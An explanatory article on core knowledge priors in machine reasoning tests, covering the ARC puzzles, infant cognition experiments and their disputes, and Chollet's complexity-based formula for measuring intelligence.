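# Core knowledge priors in tests of machine reasoning

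## What are core knowledge priors, and where do they enter a reasoning test?

Core knowledge priors are a small set of basic assumptions about the world, such as that things hold together when they move and still exist when they are out of sight. Some psychologists believe that people have these assumptions from birth or early infancy. The term "core knowledge" comes from developmental psychology, where Elizabeth Spelke of Harvard University and colleagues use it for a few early systems with which infants represent objects, agents, number and space. "Prior" comes from statistics and machine learning, where it means knowledge or an assumption that a system has before it sees any examples of a task. Designers of reasoning tests for machines combined the two ideas because they wanted to compare people and AI systems fairly. They hope that if a puzzle requires only what every infant has, neither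 schooling nor a huge amount of training text will give one solver a head start.

The best-known test built on this hope is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published it in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs it as a series. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of interactive games. Chollet wrote down which priors the puzzles require, which test designers rarely do.

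### Why a learner needs assumptions

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* distinguishes between a solver's prior knowledge, which it has before it meets the task, and its experience, the new and relevant information it picks up about the task. In a grid puzzle, the experience is a few worked examples. The No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer, shows that a solver can't rely on the examples alone and start with no prior knowledge.

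Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight possible sorts of bowl. A learner tastes six of them and has to predict whether the remaining two are tasty. There are four possibilities: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both bowls right in one case, both wrong in another, and one right in the other two. Its average error is therefore one half, no better than tossing a coin. This is true of any method, so after six bad bowls, a learner that expects more bad ones does as well, on average, as a learner that expects good ones.

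The theorem's averaging gives every conceivable world the same weight, including all those in which past data are no help in predicting the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they reject the popular conclusion that all learning methods are equally good. They do accept that any procedure for drawing conclusions from data must have a built-in bias towards some conclusions, and that no such bias suits every possible world. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, draws the same lesson from the theorem: "to learn from data, one must make assumptions about it".

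Researchers disagree about how specific those assumptions have to be. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that even a very general one helps a great deal. Real data have far more regularity than random data, and neural networks tend to learn simple patterns. When Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, networks designed for computer vision could still learn from them, even though the images had no spatial structure. Even language models with random, untrained weights assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones. On this view, a learner might need little more than a preference for simplicity. That preference is still a prior, and the worked example below can help to show whether it is enough for a puzzle with three examples.

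### The theory of core knowledge

In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) propose that people start with four systems and build later skills and beliefs on them. They present this theory as an alternative to two older views of the mind, as a single all-purpose learning device or as a large collection of special-purpose mechanisms. The object system follows three principles: objects move as connected, bounded wholes (cohesion), they travel along unbroken paths (continuity), and they do not affect each other at a distance (contact). The agent system represents agents as acting efficiently to reach goals. The number system gives a rough sense of how many things there are and allows comparison, addition and subtraction. The geometry system captures the shape of the surroundings, including distances and angles. Spelke and Kinzler also suggested a fifth system, for social partners, and Spelke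 (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, now counts six: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that measure how long infants look at events.

Chollet adopted the four-system version. He granted that psychologists had not settled the exact list of innate priors, but called the theory a credible foundation for a test. He set aside priors that are reflexes, such as a newborn's grasp, as too closely tied to the human body. He counted general assumptions about how to learn as part of intelligence itself, so the test should measure them. That leaves knowledge about things in the outside world, which the test has to hold constant. He admitted that the borders between these categories are fluid. The brain's navigation machinery, for instance, could count either as knowledge of the world or as a way of learning about it.

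The age limit for core knowledge priors has risen. In 2019 Chollet wrote of innate priors, and Spelke describes the core systems as working at birth. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) instead describes priors that children acquire very early, "typically before age four". By four a child talks and has spent years handling toys, so the later limit includes much that the child has learned.

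### The ARC puzzle format

An ARC puzzle consists of grids that range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, with each cell in one of ten colours. The solver first sees at least two demonstration pairs, usually three, each made up of an input grid and its correct output grid. The solver then gets a test input and has to produce the output grid from scratch, including its height, its width and the colour of every cell. The solver gets no verbal explanation of the rule. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input, and the current rules allow two. The score is the share of puzzles that the solver gets right.

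People wrote the puzzles by hand and gave each one a different rule, so that practice on one should not reveal the rule of the next. The organizers also keep some puzzles private for official scoring. Human solvers normally see coloured squares on a screen, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* describes the files as lists of whole numbers matched arbitrarily to colours. The numbers are only labels, so an 8 does not represent a larger amount than a 2.

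The oatmeal problem also arises here, on a much larger scale. A grid of 10 by 10 cells can be filled with ten colours in 10<sup>100</sup> ways, and three demonstration pairs logically exclude none of them as the answer to a new input. Yet a person needs only about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### A worked example: the sliding shape

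One of Chollet's illustrations is a puzzle in which a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. In the cut-down version below, 0 is an empty cell, 2 is red and 8 is blue.

```
input               output
2 0 0 0 0 8 8       0 0 0 2 0 8 8
2 2 0 0 0 8 8       0 0 0 2 2 8 8
```

Suppose a second demonstration pair has the same two shapes in a taller grid. Red starts above blue with two empty rows between them, and in the output it has dropped two rows. In the test input, red is to the right of blue with four empty columns between them. The correct answer is to slide red four columns left, until it touches the blue square. Most readers will see this at once, so it is easy to overlook how many steps it takes.

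| Step | What the solver does | Prior or inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treats the grid as a space in which cells lie beside, above and below one another | Prior (geometry) |
| 2 | Takes the three adjoining 2s as one thing and the four 8s as another | Prior (objectness), with some inference |
| 3 | Takes the red shape in the output to be the one from the input, in a new place | Prior (object persistence) |
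| 4 | Notices that blue stays still while red moves, three columns in one pair and two rows in the other | Inference |
| 5 | Thinks of touching as a natural place for a movement to end | Prior (contact) |
| 6 | Drops "three columns to the right", which fails on the second pair, and keeps "towards blue until they touch" | Inference |
| 7 | Works out the direction and distance for the test input and draws the result | Inference |

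Step 2 is less clear-cut than the others. The objectness prior leads the solver to expect that the grid contains objects, and that adjoining cells of one colour are good candidates. But Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) observe in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* that the same group of cells can form an object in one puzzle and not in another, because cells form an object when they change together. The solver therefore has to find the right grouping and the right rule at the same time. A person may also see the red shape as *trying* to reach the blue one, which would involve the goal-directedness prior. Chollet considers such readings useful, though perhaps not strictly necessary.

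Without the priors, a solver might treat the first grid as 14 unrelated numbers and record how six of them change. That record would fit the first pair but be useless for the second. Even with the priors, more than one rule fits the examples. "Red moves" and "the shape that is not a square moves" both fit the two pairs, and both give the right answer to the test. If the test input had contained a red square and a blue L-shape, the two rules would have given different answers, and a solver could not have told from the examples which was right.

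The example also suggests an answer to the question about simplicity. How simple a rule is depends on the language in which someone writes it down. In a language that has "slide until contact" as an instruction, the rule takes one line. In a language that can only read and write single cells, it takes a fair-sized program, and some useless rule may well be shorter. With thousands of examples the difference hardly matters. With three it does, as a standard guarantee that Goldblum and colleagues use makes plain. With probability 1 − δ,

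error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √( (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where n is the number of examples and P is the weight that the learner gave to the rule before it saw any of them. Set n to 3, δ to 0.05 and the error on the examples to zero. The right-hand side then drops below 1, the point at which the guarantee begins to promise anything, only if P is above about one in twenty. This is a worst-case calculation, and it treats each pair as a single right-or-wrong trial, although a whole output grid gives away much more than that. A real solver can manage with weaker priors. Still, a solver with so few examples must have started out with something close to the right rule among its favourites. Chollet, for his part, does not expect the simplest program that fits the demonstration pairs to generalize well.

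### Fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge

The test designers want to measure the ability used in steps 4, 6 and 7, which psychologists call fluid intelligence. Raymond Cattell first distinguished this ability to work out a new problem from what is in front of you from crystallized ability, such as reading and writing, which comes from experience. Acquired knowledge includes whatever a solver has learned from language, culture, schooling or practice. If the puzzle above had marked the direction of movement with an arrow, solving it would have taken acquired knowledge, because only people who know the convention understand an arrow. ARC Prize gives the example of written English, which would disadvantage people who do not speak the language and AI systems without extensive training on text.

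In people, skill and the general ability to learn are hard to separate, and there is often no need to separate them. Chollet notes that nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have had the general ability to learn it. This does not follow for a machine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor what its builders learned from making it carried over to much beyond similar board games. A program can also solve intelligence test puzzles without a general ability to learn. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote one called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in such tests. In Chollet's view, the programmer solves the problem in such cases by working out the general form of the solution, and the machine only carries it out.

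### Two ways for a score to mislead

An ARC score counts only solved puzzles, so a failure at step 1 lowers it as much as a failure at step 6. A solver might receive the grid as a string of digits and not register that a 2 in one row lies directly above a 2 in the next. It would never find the red shape, so it would fail however good it was at comparing rules. Its low score would look like weak reasoning, but the cause would be a missing prior. Some teams also report the share of individual cells they get right, which can be more informative according to ARC Prize. That figure can also mislead, because a solver that returned the first input grid above unchanged would get 8 of the 14 cells right.

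The opposite error arises when a solver has too much prior knowledge. After training on thousands of sliding puzzles, a system may recognize the type immediately and need hardly any of the inference in steps 4 and 6. Its correct answer earns the same point as one from a solver that worked out the rule for the first time. Chollet advises testers to regard a system with fewer priors than the test assumes as disadvantaged, and not to use the test at all on a system with more. This advice is hard to follow with a model trained on a large part of the internet, because nobody has a full list of what it knows.

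Both errors can also affect a single result, since a model can lose points through poor perception and gain others from familiar patterns. In December 2024 OpenAI's experimental model o3-preview scored 87% on ARC-AGI-1, which no system had come close to solving in the previous five years. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* describes this as a step change in AI's ability to generalize. Whether that is correct depends on what the model already knew before it saw the puzzles, which nobody can determine from the score alone.

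## How good is the evidence that people are born with them?

To say that people are born with core knowledge is to make three claims. The first is that the knowledge is early, meaning that infants have it within months of birth. The second is that it is universal, meaning that people have it whatever their language, culture or schooling. The third is that it is innate, meaning that they do not have to learn it. Knowledge can be early or universal without being innate. Newborns already respond differently to different languages because of what they heard in the womb, and nearly everyone knows that fire burns but has to learn it. Experiments with human infants mostly bear on the first claim, comparisons between cultures on the second, and experiments with newborn animals on the third.

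### The looking-time method

Infants cannot talk or follow instructions, so psychologists infer what they expect from how long they look. In a typical looking-time experiment, an infant watches one event over and over until it loses interest, which psychologists call habituation. The researchers then show it two new events, only one of which breaks a rule, such as the rule that solid things do not pass through each other. If infants on average look longer at the event that breaks the rule, the researchers infer that the infants expected the rule to hold.

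The most famous experiment of this kind tests object persistence. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, showed 21 infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees. Once an infant's looking time had fallen by half, the experimenters placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box had vanished, and the box was there again when the screen came back. The infants had already watched the full swing repeatedly, so those who had forgotten the box should have preferred the newer, shorter swing. They looked longer at the impossible event instead, and chance alone would produce so large a difference about four times in 10,000. A control group of 22 infants saw the same two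 swings with the box off to one side, out of the screen's path, and showed no overall preference.

The result contradicted the psychologist Jean Piaget, who had concluded that infants begin at about nine months to understand that objects persist, when they start lifting a cloth to get the toy underneath. Baillargeon and colleagues suggested that younger infants know the toy is there but cannot yet combine lifting the cloth with grasping the toy. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) then reported the same preference at four and a half months. At three and a half months, only the infants who habituated quickly showed it.

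### Surprise or familiarity?

If infants look longer at one event than another, they can tell the two apart, but the difference does not show why they look longer. Infants often look longer at what is new, but they may look longer at something familiar if they have not finished taking it in. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that a preference for the familiar could explain the rotating screen result, because the screen's swing in the impossible event is the one infants had already seen.

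They wrote the competing explanations as a sum. It starts with L, an infant's general level of looking. A change in the screen's movement since habituation adds S, and no change subtracts S. Likewise, a change in whether the box is present adds B, and no change subtracts B. An impossible event adds P for surprise, and a possible one subtracts P. S and B are positive for an infant that prefers novelty and negative for one that prefers the familiar.

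| What the infant saw during habituation | Looking time when the screen passes through the box | Looking time when the screen stops at the box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full swing, no box (as in 1985) | L − S + B + P | L + S + B − P | 2P − 2S |
| Screen stops at the box | L + S − B + P | L − S − B − P | 2P + 2S |

The 1985 experiment used only the first row, where infants will look longer at the impossible event if they are surprised (P above zero), but also if they like the familiar swing (S below zero). Adding the differences from both rows cancels the S terms, which have opposite signs, and leaves only surprise. Bogartz and colleagues therefore habituated 36 infants to different events and tested them all on the same set. Novelty and familiarity accounted for the looking times, and whether an event was possible made no difference. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those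 who had seen the first event fewer times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as this account predicts. In the same year, Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen drew a similar conclusion from work with eight-month-olds. Marshall Haith had warned in 1988 that short-lived afterimages might explain some of these results, in which case the infants would not need to know that anything was hidden.

Baillargeon and colleagues can partly answer this objection with their 1985 control group. If infants only liked the familiar swing, moving the box aside should not have mattered. The two groups also took almost the same number of trials to habituate (7.35 and 7.32), so they seem to have been about equally habituated to the familiar event. However, the control infants who saw the full swing first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials, and the researchers analysed the two groups separately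 instead of testing whether they differed. The rotating-screen result is too disputed to support the claim about object persistence by itself.

Some psychologists object to the looking-time method as a whole. In 2022 Spelke published *What Babies Know*, a book arguing for core knowledge, and a journal later printed her summary of it with 25 commentaries and her reply. Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler complain in their commentary that the method reduces everything an infant does to one number, and that researchers accept a preference for either the novel or the familiar as a sign that infants can tell them apart. They add that infants' faces often show no surprise at supposedly surprising events. Spelke replies that looking is how infants explore, and that experiments on reaching support all the findings about objects that she cites. This is a good reply to the worry about relying on one measure,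 but it does less to settle what any particular long look means.

### What infants know about objects

Other experiments show gaps in infants' object knowledge that matter to anyone building a test on it. Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. When the two visible ends moved together, the infants treated them as parts of one object, looking longer if the researchers removed the block and revealed two short pieces. When the rod stood still, they had no preference, although adults see a single rod in both cases. Later eye-tracking studies found that infants perceived the moving rod as whole if they watched its ends, but not if they watched the block or the background.

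Infants also make little use of what things look like. Fei Xu and Susan Carey let ten-month-olds watch a toy duck and a child's shoe come out from opposite sides of a screen, one at a time. When the screen was gone, the infants were no more surprised by one object than by two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe differed, but did not conclude that there were two things. Infants did expect two objects when there were two screens with a visible gap between them, since a single object could not have crossed the gap unseen. Infants of about nine months also succeeded with one screen if an adult named the objects with two different words.

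Evidence on the contact principle comes from even younger infants. Three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier and touch an object, which lit up on contact. Once the barrier was gone, they expected the hand to take the direct route. They had no such expectation if the object had lit up before the hand reached it.

Together, these studies make a reasonable case that infants follow connected, solid things through space within the first half-year. They do so mainly by tracking movement. A grid puzzle contains no movement, so its solver has to find objects in still patterns of colour, which young infants do badly. The use of a screen may also matter, since Spelke notes that experiments on continuous motion sometimes fail when researchers replace real objects with video. She suspects the cause is editing, which often makes things on video jump from place to place.

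### Small numbers, large numbers and counting

In 1992 Karen Wynn reported that five-month-olds can add and subtract. An infant saw one doll on a small stage, a screen hid it, and a second doll went behind the screen. Carey (2002) recounts in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants* that infants looked longer when the lowered screen revealed one object than when it revealed two. They also looked longer at two objects after "2 − 1" and at three after "1 + 1". Wynn concluded that infants represent the number of hidden things and can calculate with it.

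Familiarity is a problem here too, because in the first two cases the wrong answer is also the number of dolls the infant saw at the start. This objection doesn't apply to the "1 + 1 = 3" case, where the infants had seen neither two nor three dolls at the start, but they may have looked longer at three dolls because there was more to look at. Moore and Cocas (2006), in *Perception Precedes Computation*, obtained Wynn's result using her fairly lenient statistics, but their fuller analysis showed that girls and boys behaved differently and that the boys did not fit her prediction.

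In *Do infants understand simple arithmetic*, Simon, Hespos and Rochat replicated Wynn's finding and showed that infants still reacted to a wrong number of objects when the objects changed identity behind the screen. They also raised a simpler explanation, that infants rely on what they know about physical objects. An infant that keeps track of two hidden dolls can notice that one is missing without doing any arithmetic. If this explanation is right, Wynn's experiment is another test of object persistence.

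Researchers still dispute how reliable the effect is. After another team failed to reproduce it, Wynn replied in *Findings of Addition and Subtraction in Infants Are Robust and Consistent* (2000) that the findings were much more consistent than her critics suggested. *Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) pooled 12 studies with 550 infants and found a modest average effect in the direction Wynn had reported. *Baby Einstein* (2019), a critique on the statistics blog Replication Index, argues that journals' preference for positive results inflated that average. It also points out that Wynn's original result passed the usual threshold for statistical significance only with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction and is easier to pass.

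A different kind of evidence supports a rough sense of larger numbers. Newborns who hear a string of 4 or 12 syllables look longer at a picture with the matching number of objects, but they fail with 4 and 8. Xu and Spelke found that infants can tell 8 dots from 16 by six months. Whether infants can tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them, and they can detect finer ratios as they get older. Recordings of brain activity suggest that both infants and adults handle one to three things as separate individuals and larger sets as a single group.

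A person who can only track up to three objects exactly and estimate larger numbers cannot count, or tell seven from eight. Some studies have found that deaf adults who grew up without a shared sign language, and who communicate with their own gestures, have only a limited grasp of exact numbers. Counting exactly above three therefore seems to depend partly on acquired knowledge, even though counting to ten feels elementary to anyone who has been to school.

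### Rooms, shapes and the Munduruku

Researchers first found the geometry system in rats. In Ken Cheng's experiments in the 1980s, rats saw where food lay in a rectangular room and were then disoriented. They searched for the food by the distances and directions of the walls, and ignored a white wall among black ones and a smell near the food. Linda Hermer and Spelke repeated the procedure with 18-month-old children, whom they disoriented by turning them slowly with their eyes closed. Like the rats, the children searched by the shape of the room. They ignored bright walls and attractive toys, although they used such landmarks when they were not disoriented. In later experiments, children could reorient themselves in a square room that patterns of dots made look slightly rectangular. They could not do so in a slightly rectangular room that the dots made look square.

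Children have had plenty of time to learn by eighteen months, so these experiments are weaker evidence of inborn knowledge than those with five-month-olds. They also concern the layout of rooms, which is fairly different from the flat figures in a puzzle.

For flat figures, the best-known evidence comes from the Munduruku, an Amazonian people in Brazil. In 2006 Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard and colleagues showed sets of six drawings to Munduruku children and adults, most of whom had little or no schooling, and asked them to pick the odd one out. They chose correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-sixth expected from guessing. They recognized straight lines, parallels, right angles and closed figures without having been taught geometry. They did much worse when the odd drawing was a mirror image or differed by a geometric transformation.

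This is evidence that some geometry is universal, or at least does not depend on schooling. It does little to show whether that geometry is innate, since even the youngest participants had years of experience with paths, houses and tools. *Discrimination of Small Forms in a Deviant-Detection Paradigm by 10-month-old Infants* reports that several studies support a dedicated system for Euclidean geometry, but that important questions about its properties remain open.

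### Newborn chicks

The review *Origins of Knowledge* observes that findings from infants a few months old fit both rapid early learning and knowledge that needs no learning. AI models trained on video have learned some of the same physical expectations, so learning them from experience is at least possible. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to control everything an infant sees from birth, which *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* rules out on ethical grounds. Researchers usually study chicks instead. Chicks can walk on their first day, need no parent to survive, and become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, so they will approach it in a test.

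In 1995 Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara found that newly hatched chicks recognize a partly hidden object. Human infants had appeared unable to do the same with Kellman and Spelke's rod until they were four months old. But in 2006 another team found that newborn babies perceived a rod as whole when it moved in rapid jumps, a kind of motion that their immature visual system can process. Vallortigara concludes that an innate ability may not show itself at birth if the senses it relies on are not ready.

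Chicks do not have a complete understanding of objects either. According to the review *Thinking chickens*, two-day-old chicks pass some tests with fully hidden objects and fail others. They remember that a hidden object exists, but have trouble using the direction it was moving to work out where it stopped. What they recognize also depends on experience. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, the experimenters raised chicks in closed chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. Chicks raised with an object that had surfaces learned to recognize it, while chicks raised with a line drawing of the same object did not.

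These are the strongest grounds for calling any part of core knowledge innate, but they cover only object persistence and the perception of whole objects behind obstacles. They do not show that an animal without experience can interpret a drawing.

### What does "innate" mean?

David Moore and David Lewkowicz, two developmental psychologists who commented on Spelke's book, doubt that even the animal experiments prove that abilities are innate. They think every ability develops through an interaction of genes and experience that begins at conception. Raising an animal without a particular experience shows at most that the ability does not directly depend on it. They also warn against reasoning from fish or chicks to people, since related structures can differ in important ways, as a bird's wing differs from a human arm. They worry that calling an ability "core" discourages scientists from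 finding out how it develops.

Spelke answers that nobody could meet such a standard. An experimenter cannot remove all stimulation from a living animal, because even its own heartbeat is a stimulus, so scientists have to test the specific explanations that are plausible. In response to another commentator, she also revised her definition, and now calls an ability innate if it works the first time an infant receives usable information about the things it applies to. This allows for development before birth. Unborn mice, for example, produce patterns of brain activity that resemble what an animal sees when it moves forward, and Spelke speculates that similar activity might prepare infants for solid, moving objects.

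Under this definition, much of the disagreement is about which question deserves study. Moore and Lewkowicz accept that some abilities work at birth, and Spelke accepts that something before birth must produce them. A factual dispute about humans remains, because many of the findings Spelke cites come from infants several months old, who may already have learned the abilities being tested.

An older case shows how hard it is to separate what is innate from what is learned. Eleanor Gibson, who taught Spelke, Adolph and Schmuckler, found in the 1950s and 1960s that rats raised in the dark avoided an apparent drop as soon as they were brought into the light. She concluded that this avoidance was innate. By the 2000s, according to Adolph and Schmuckler, she had come to believe that animals may perceive depth without learning but must learn what a drop means for their own bodies.

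### Which of the claims does a test of machines need?

A test that compares people with machines depends mainly on the claim that the knowledge is universal. The people who take it are adults or children well past infancy, and knowledge they all have by then gives none of them an advantage, whether it came from their genes or their first six months. Early appearance is indirect evidence of universality, since a five-month-old cannot have learned anything from school or books. Innateness matters to a designer who wants to treat the priors as a starting point that required no learning, as Chollet did at first.

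Universality is also the claim that researchers have tested least directly. The infants in the rotating-screen experiments came from the areas around Philadelphia, Champaign in Illinois, and Amherst in Massachusetts. The argument that all humans share these infants' expectations rests largely on how young the infants were and on the similar behaviour of rats and chicks. The argument is fair, and nobody has found a people who expect hidden objects to vanish, but universality is still an inference.

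Having core knowledge is also different from being able to use it in a puzzle. Spelke describes the core systems as unconscious. In a room without landmarks, many disoriented adults say they are guessing, even as they search only the corners that fit the room's shape. Vallortigara and colleagues found something similar with the tendency to place small numbers on the left and large ones on the right. Italian adults, Italian preschoolers and adults of the Himba, an African people without writing, all showed it in indirect tasks, but only the Italian adults showed it in an explicit one. Someone solving a puzzle has to notice a relation and apply it on purpose, and evidence from infants' looking times is not enough to show that everyone can do so.

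Several items on test designers' lists have weaker support than objects and very small numbers:

- **Symmetry, rotation and reflection.** None of the experiments on rooms tests them, and the Munduruku found mirror images and transformations hardest. Spelke does propose a core system for the forms of things, but says that researchers have studied it least.
- **Scaling.** Children who have lost their bearings rely on how far away the walls are. That is evidence that they register size, and does not show that they would treat a shape and its enlarged copy as the same.
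- **Containment.** *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect “core” mechanics* lists containment among the things infants quickly come to know, along with support and one object launching another. But this is the kind of containment in which a ball moves along with the cup that holds it. A coloured cell inside a closed outline on a grid has no such mechanical tie to the outline.
- **Goal-directedness.** Infants expect agents to act efficiently, yet one study found no such expectation in three-year-olds. Rongzhi Liu and Fei Xu also showed preschoolers and adults a few agents that took needlessly long routes, and both groups readily changed their predictions. They gave up their expectations about solid objects less easily.

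## How should prior knowledge count in a measure of intelligence?

Even if psychologists agreed on which priors people share, test designers would still have to decide how to count them. They could treat useful knowledge as part of intelligence and give credit for it, or they could try to separate the two. Chollet argues for separating them, and in 2019 he wrote a formula that shows what this would involve.

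### Buying skill

Chollet observes that a system's skill at a known task depends on its prior knowledge and training data as well as on how well it learns. Developers with enough of either can therefore give a system as much skill as they like. For example, someone could write a chatbot by typing in an answer to every question they can think of. The chatbot's skill would come from this prior knowledge, and nobody would expect it to cope with a question its author had not foreseen.

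Training data can also raise a program's skill without making it better at handling unfamiliar situations, though this is less obvious. Chollet describes a hypothetical program that stores every situation it has seen in a video game, together with a good move. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, this program could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling the unfamiliar, because that depends only on how it judges similarity. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

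A test should therefore look at how a system handles novelty, but an input can be new to a system with hand-written rules even though its programmers planned for it. So Chollet wants to measure what he calls developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before.

### Which priors to control for

Chollet distinguishes three kinds of human prior and wants a test to hold only core knowledge constant. He sets aside sensorimotor priors, such as the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head turns. He treats meta-learning priors as part of the ability he wants to measure. These might include the assumptions that events have causes and that the world is made of parts within larger parts.

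A system without knowledge priors, such as those about objects and space, would learn human tasks slowly even if it were very good at learning. A system with a lot of extra knowledge about a task would look better at learning than it is. Chollet thinks these priors are the reason people learn some things so efficiently, and he doesn't consider them a flaw in human intelligence. He wants all test takers to start with the same priors.

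### The parts of the formula

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills across some range of tasks, taking into account priors, experience and generalization difficulty. To make this precise, he separates the learner, or "intelligent system", from the "skill program" it produces when it trains on a task. The skill program then runs on the test by itself, with no further learning. In an ARC puzzle, the intelligent system learns from the demonstration pairs, and the skill program turns the test input into an answer.

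He measures all the quantities in terms of algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols, written H, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. Relative complexity, written H(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. Programs are strings too, so relative complexity can measure how much of one program is missing from another.

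Let S be the shortest skill program that does well enough on the test, and T the shortest one that does as well as possible in training. Then

generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

This is the share of S that someone with only T would still lack. (Chollet describes it as the share that T "explains", but his formula and discussion fit the share left unexplained.) Suppose a solver of the sliding-shape puzzle had seen only the first demonstration pair. T might be "move red three columns to the right", while S has to be "move red towards blue until they touch". Little of T would help, so the difficulty would be high. If T already worked on the test, the difficulty would be zero.

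This definition reflects Chollet's doubts about simple rules. In his example, a program learns to label points on a line from two training points, −0.75 (False) and 0.15 (True). One of the shortest rules that fits is "True if above zero", but it mislabels a new point, −0.1, which is True. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The example shows that the shortest program can discard useful information, but not that longer programs do better in general. If −0.1 had been False, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

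Priors, or P, are the share of S that the system already contains before training:

P = [ H(S) − H(S | starting system) ] / H(S)

P is 0 if the system knows nothing relevant and 1 if it already contains the solution. Irrelevant knowledge makes almost no difference, so a large library of chess openings would hardly raise P for a grid puzzle.

Experience, or E, adds up the relevant new information that the training data offer at each step:

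E = sum over all steps of [ H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data) ] / H(S)

Here "system" means the system just before the step. The term in brackets is what a perfect learner could have gained from the new data. If the actual learner doesn't absorb that information, it counts again the next time it appears, so slow learners build up a larger E. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a course and a slow one needs a hundred, Chollet counts ten steps for the fast learner and a hundred for the slow one, even if both complete the whole course.

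The last change is to make the difficulty developer-aware by including the starting system among the things one has to work from:

developer-aware difficulty = H(S | T, starting system) / H(S)

Each task then contributes

value of the task × skill × developer-aware difficulty / (P + E)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the chosen range. For each task, Chollet also averages over the courses of training that the system might go through, weighted by their probability. A course that leaves the system below the required skill adds nothing, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower score.

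### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that S is 100 bits long and that two systems, A and B, both reach the required skill. A starts with 20 of the 100 bits and gets 30 from training, while B starts with 80 and gets 10. T lacks 60 of the bits in S, so the difficulty is 0.6 before accounting for what the developers built in.

| | A | B, before adjusting the difficulty | B, after adjusting it |
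|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Experience (E) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P + E | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Difficulty / (P + E) | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

B needed only a third as much experience as A, so a test that measured only learning speed would rank B higher. Dividing by P + E reverses the order, but the value for B in the middle column is still too high. B's developers supplied 80 of the 100 bits, so at most 20 can be missing, and its developer-aware difficulty is at most 0.2. In general, this difficulty cannot exceed about 1 − P. A's difficulty can stay at 0.6 if the 20 bits it started with are among the 40 that T supplies anyway.

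Built-in knowledge therefore lowers B's result in two ways, by raising P and by making the task easier. B ends up with less than a fifth of A's result, although the two systems are equally skilled. If the developers had built in the entire solution, the difficulty and the result would both be zero.

P and E need not add up to 1, because a system can pass the test with a longer program than S and can also need the same information several times.

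### Rules for a fair test

In principle, the formula allows a comparison between systems with different priors. If two systems reach the same skill with the same experience, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent. But Chollet considers it impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, so he recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar. That is why he would not use a test on systems with more priors than it assumes. His other rules for test designers are:

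- List every prior that the test assumes. According to Chollet, intelligence tests for people assume many and never describe them.
- Keep the list as close as possible to innate human knowledge, and revise it as psychologists learn more.
- Leave out acquired knowledge, including concepts such as "cat" and games such as chess that people may have practised.

Experience needs similar limits. The tasks should be unknown to the developers, and nobody should be able to generate endless practice examples. A system should need no more practice than a person would. All the systems compared must be able to reach the same skill level on the same tasks, and the testers must set that level in advance. The system that reaches it with the least experience is the most intelligent.

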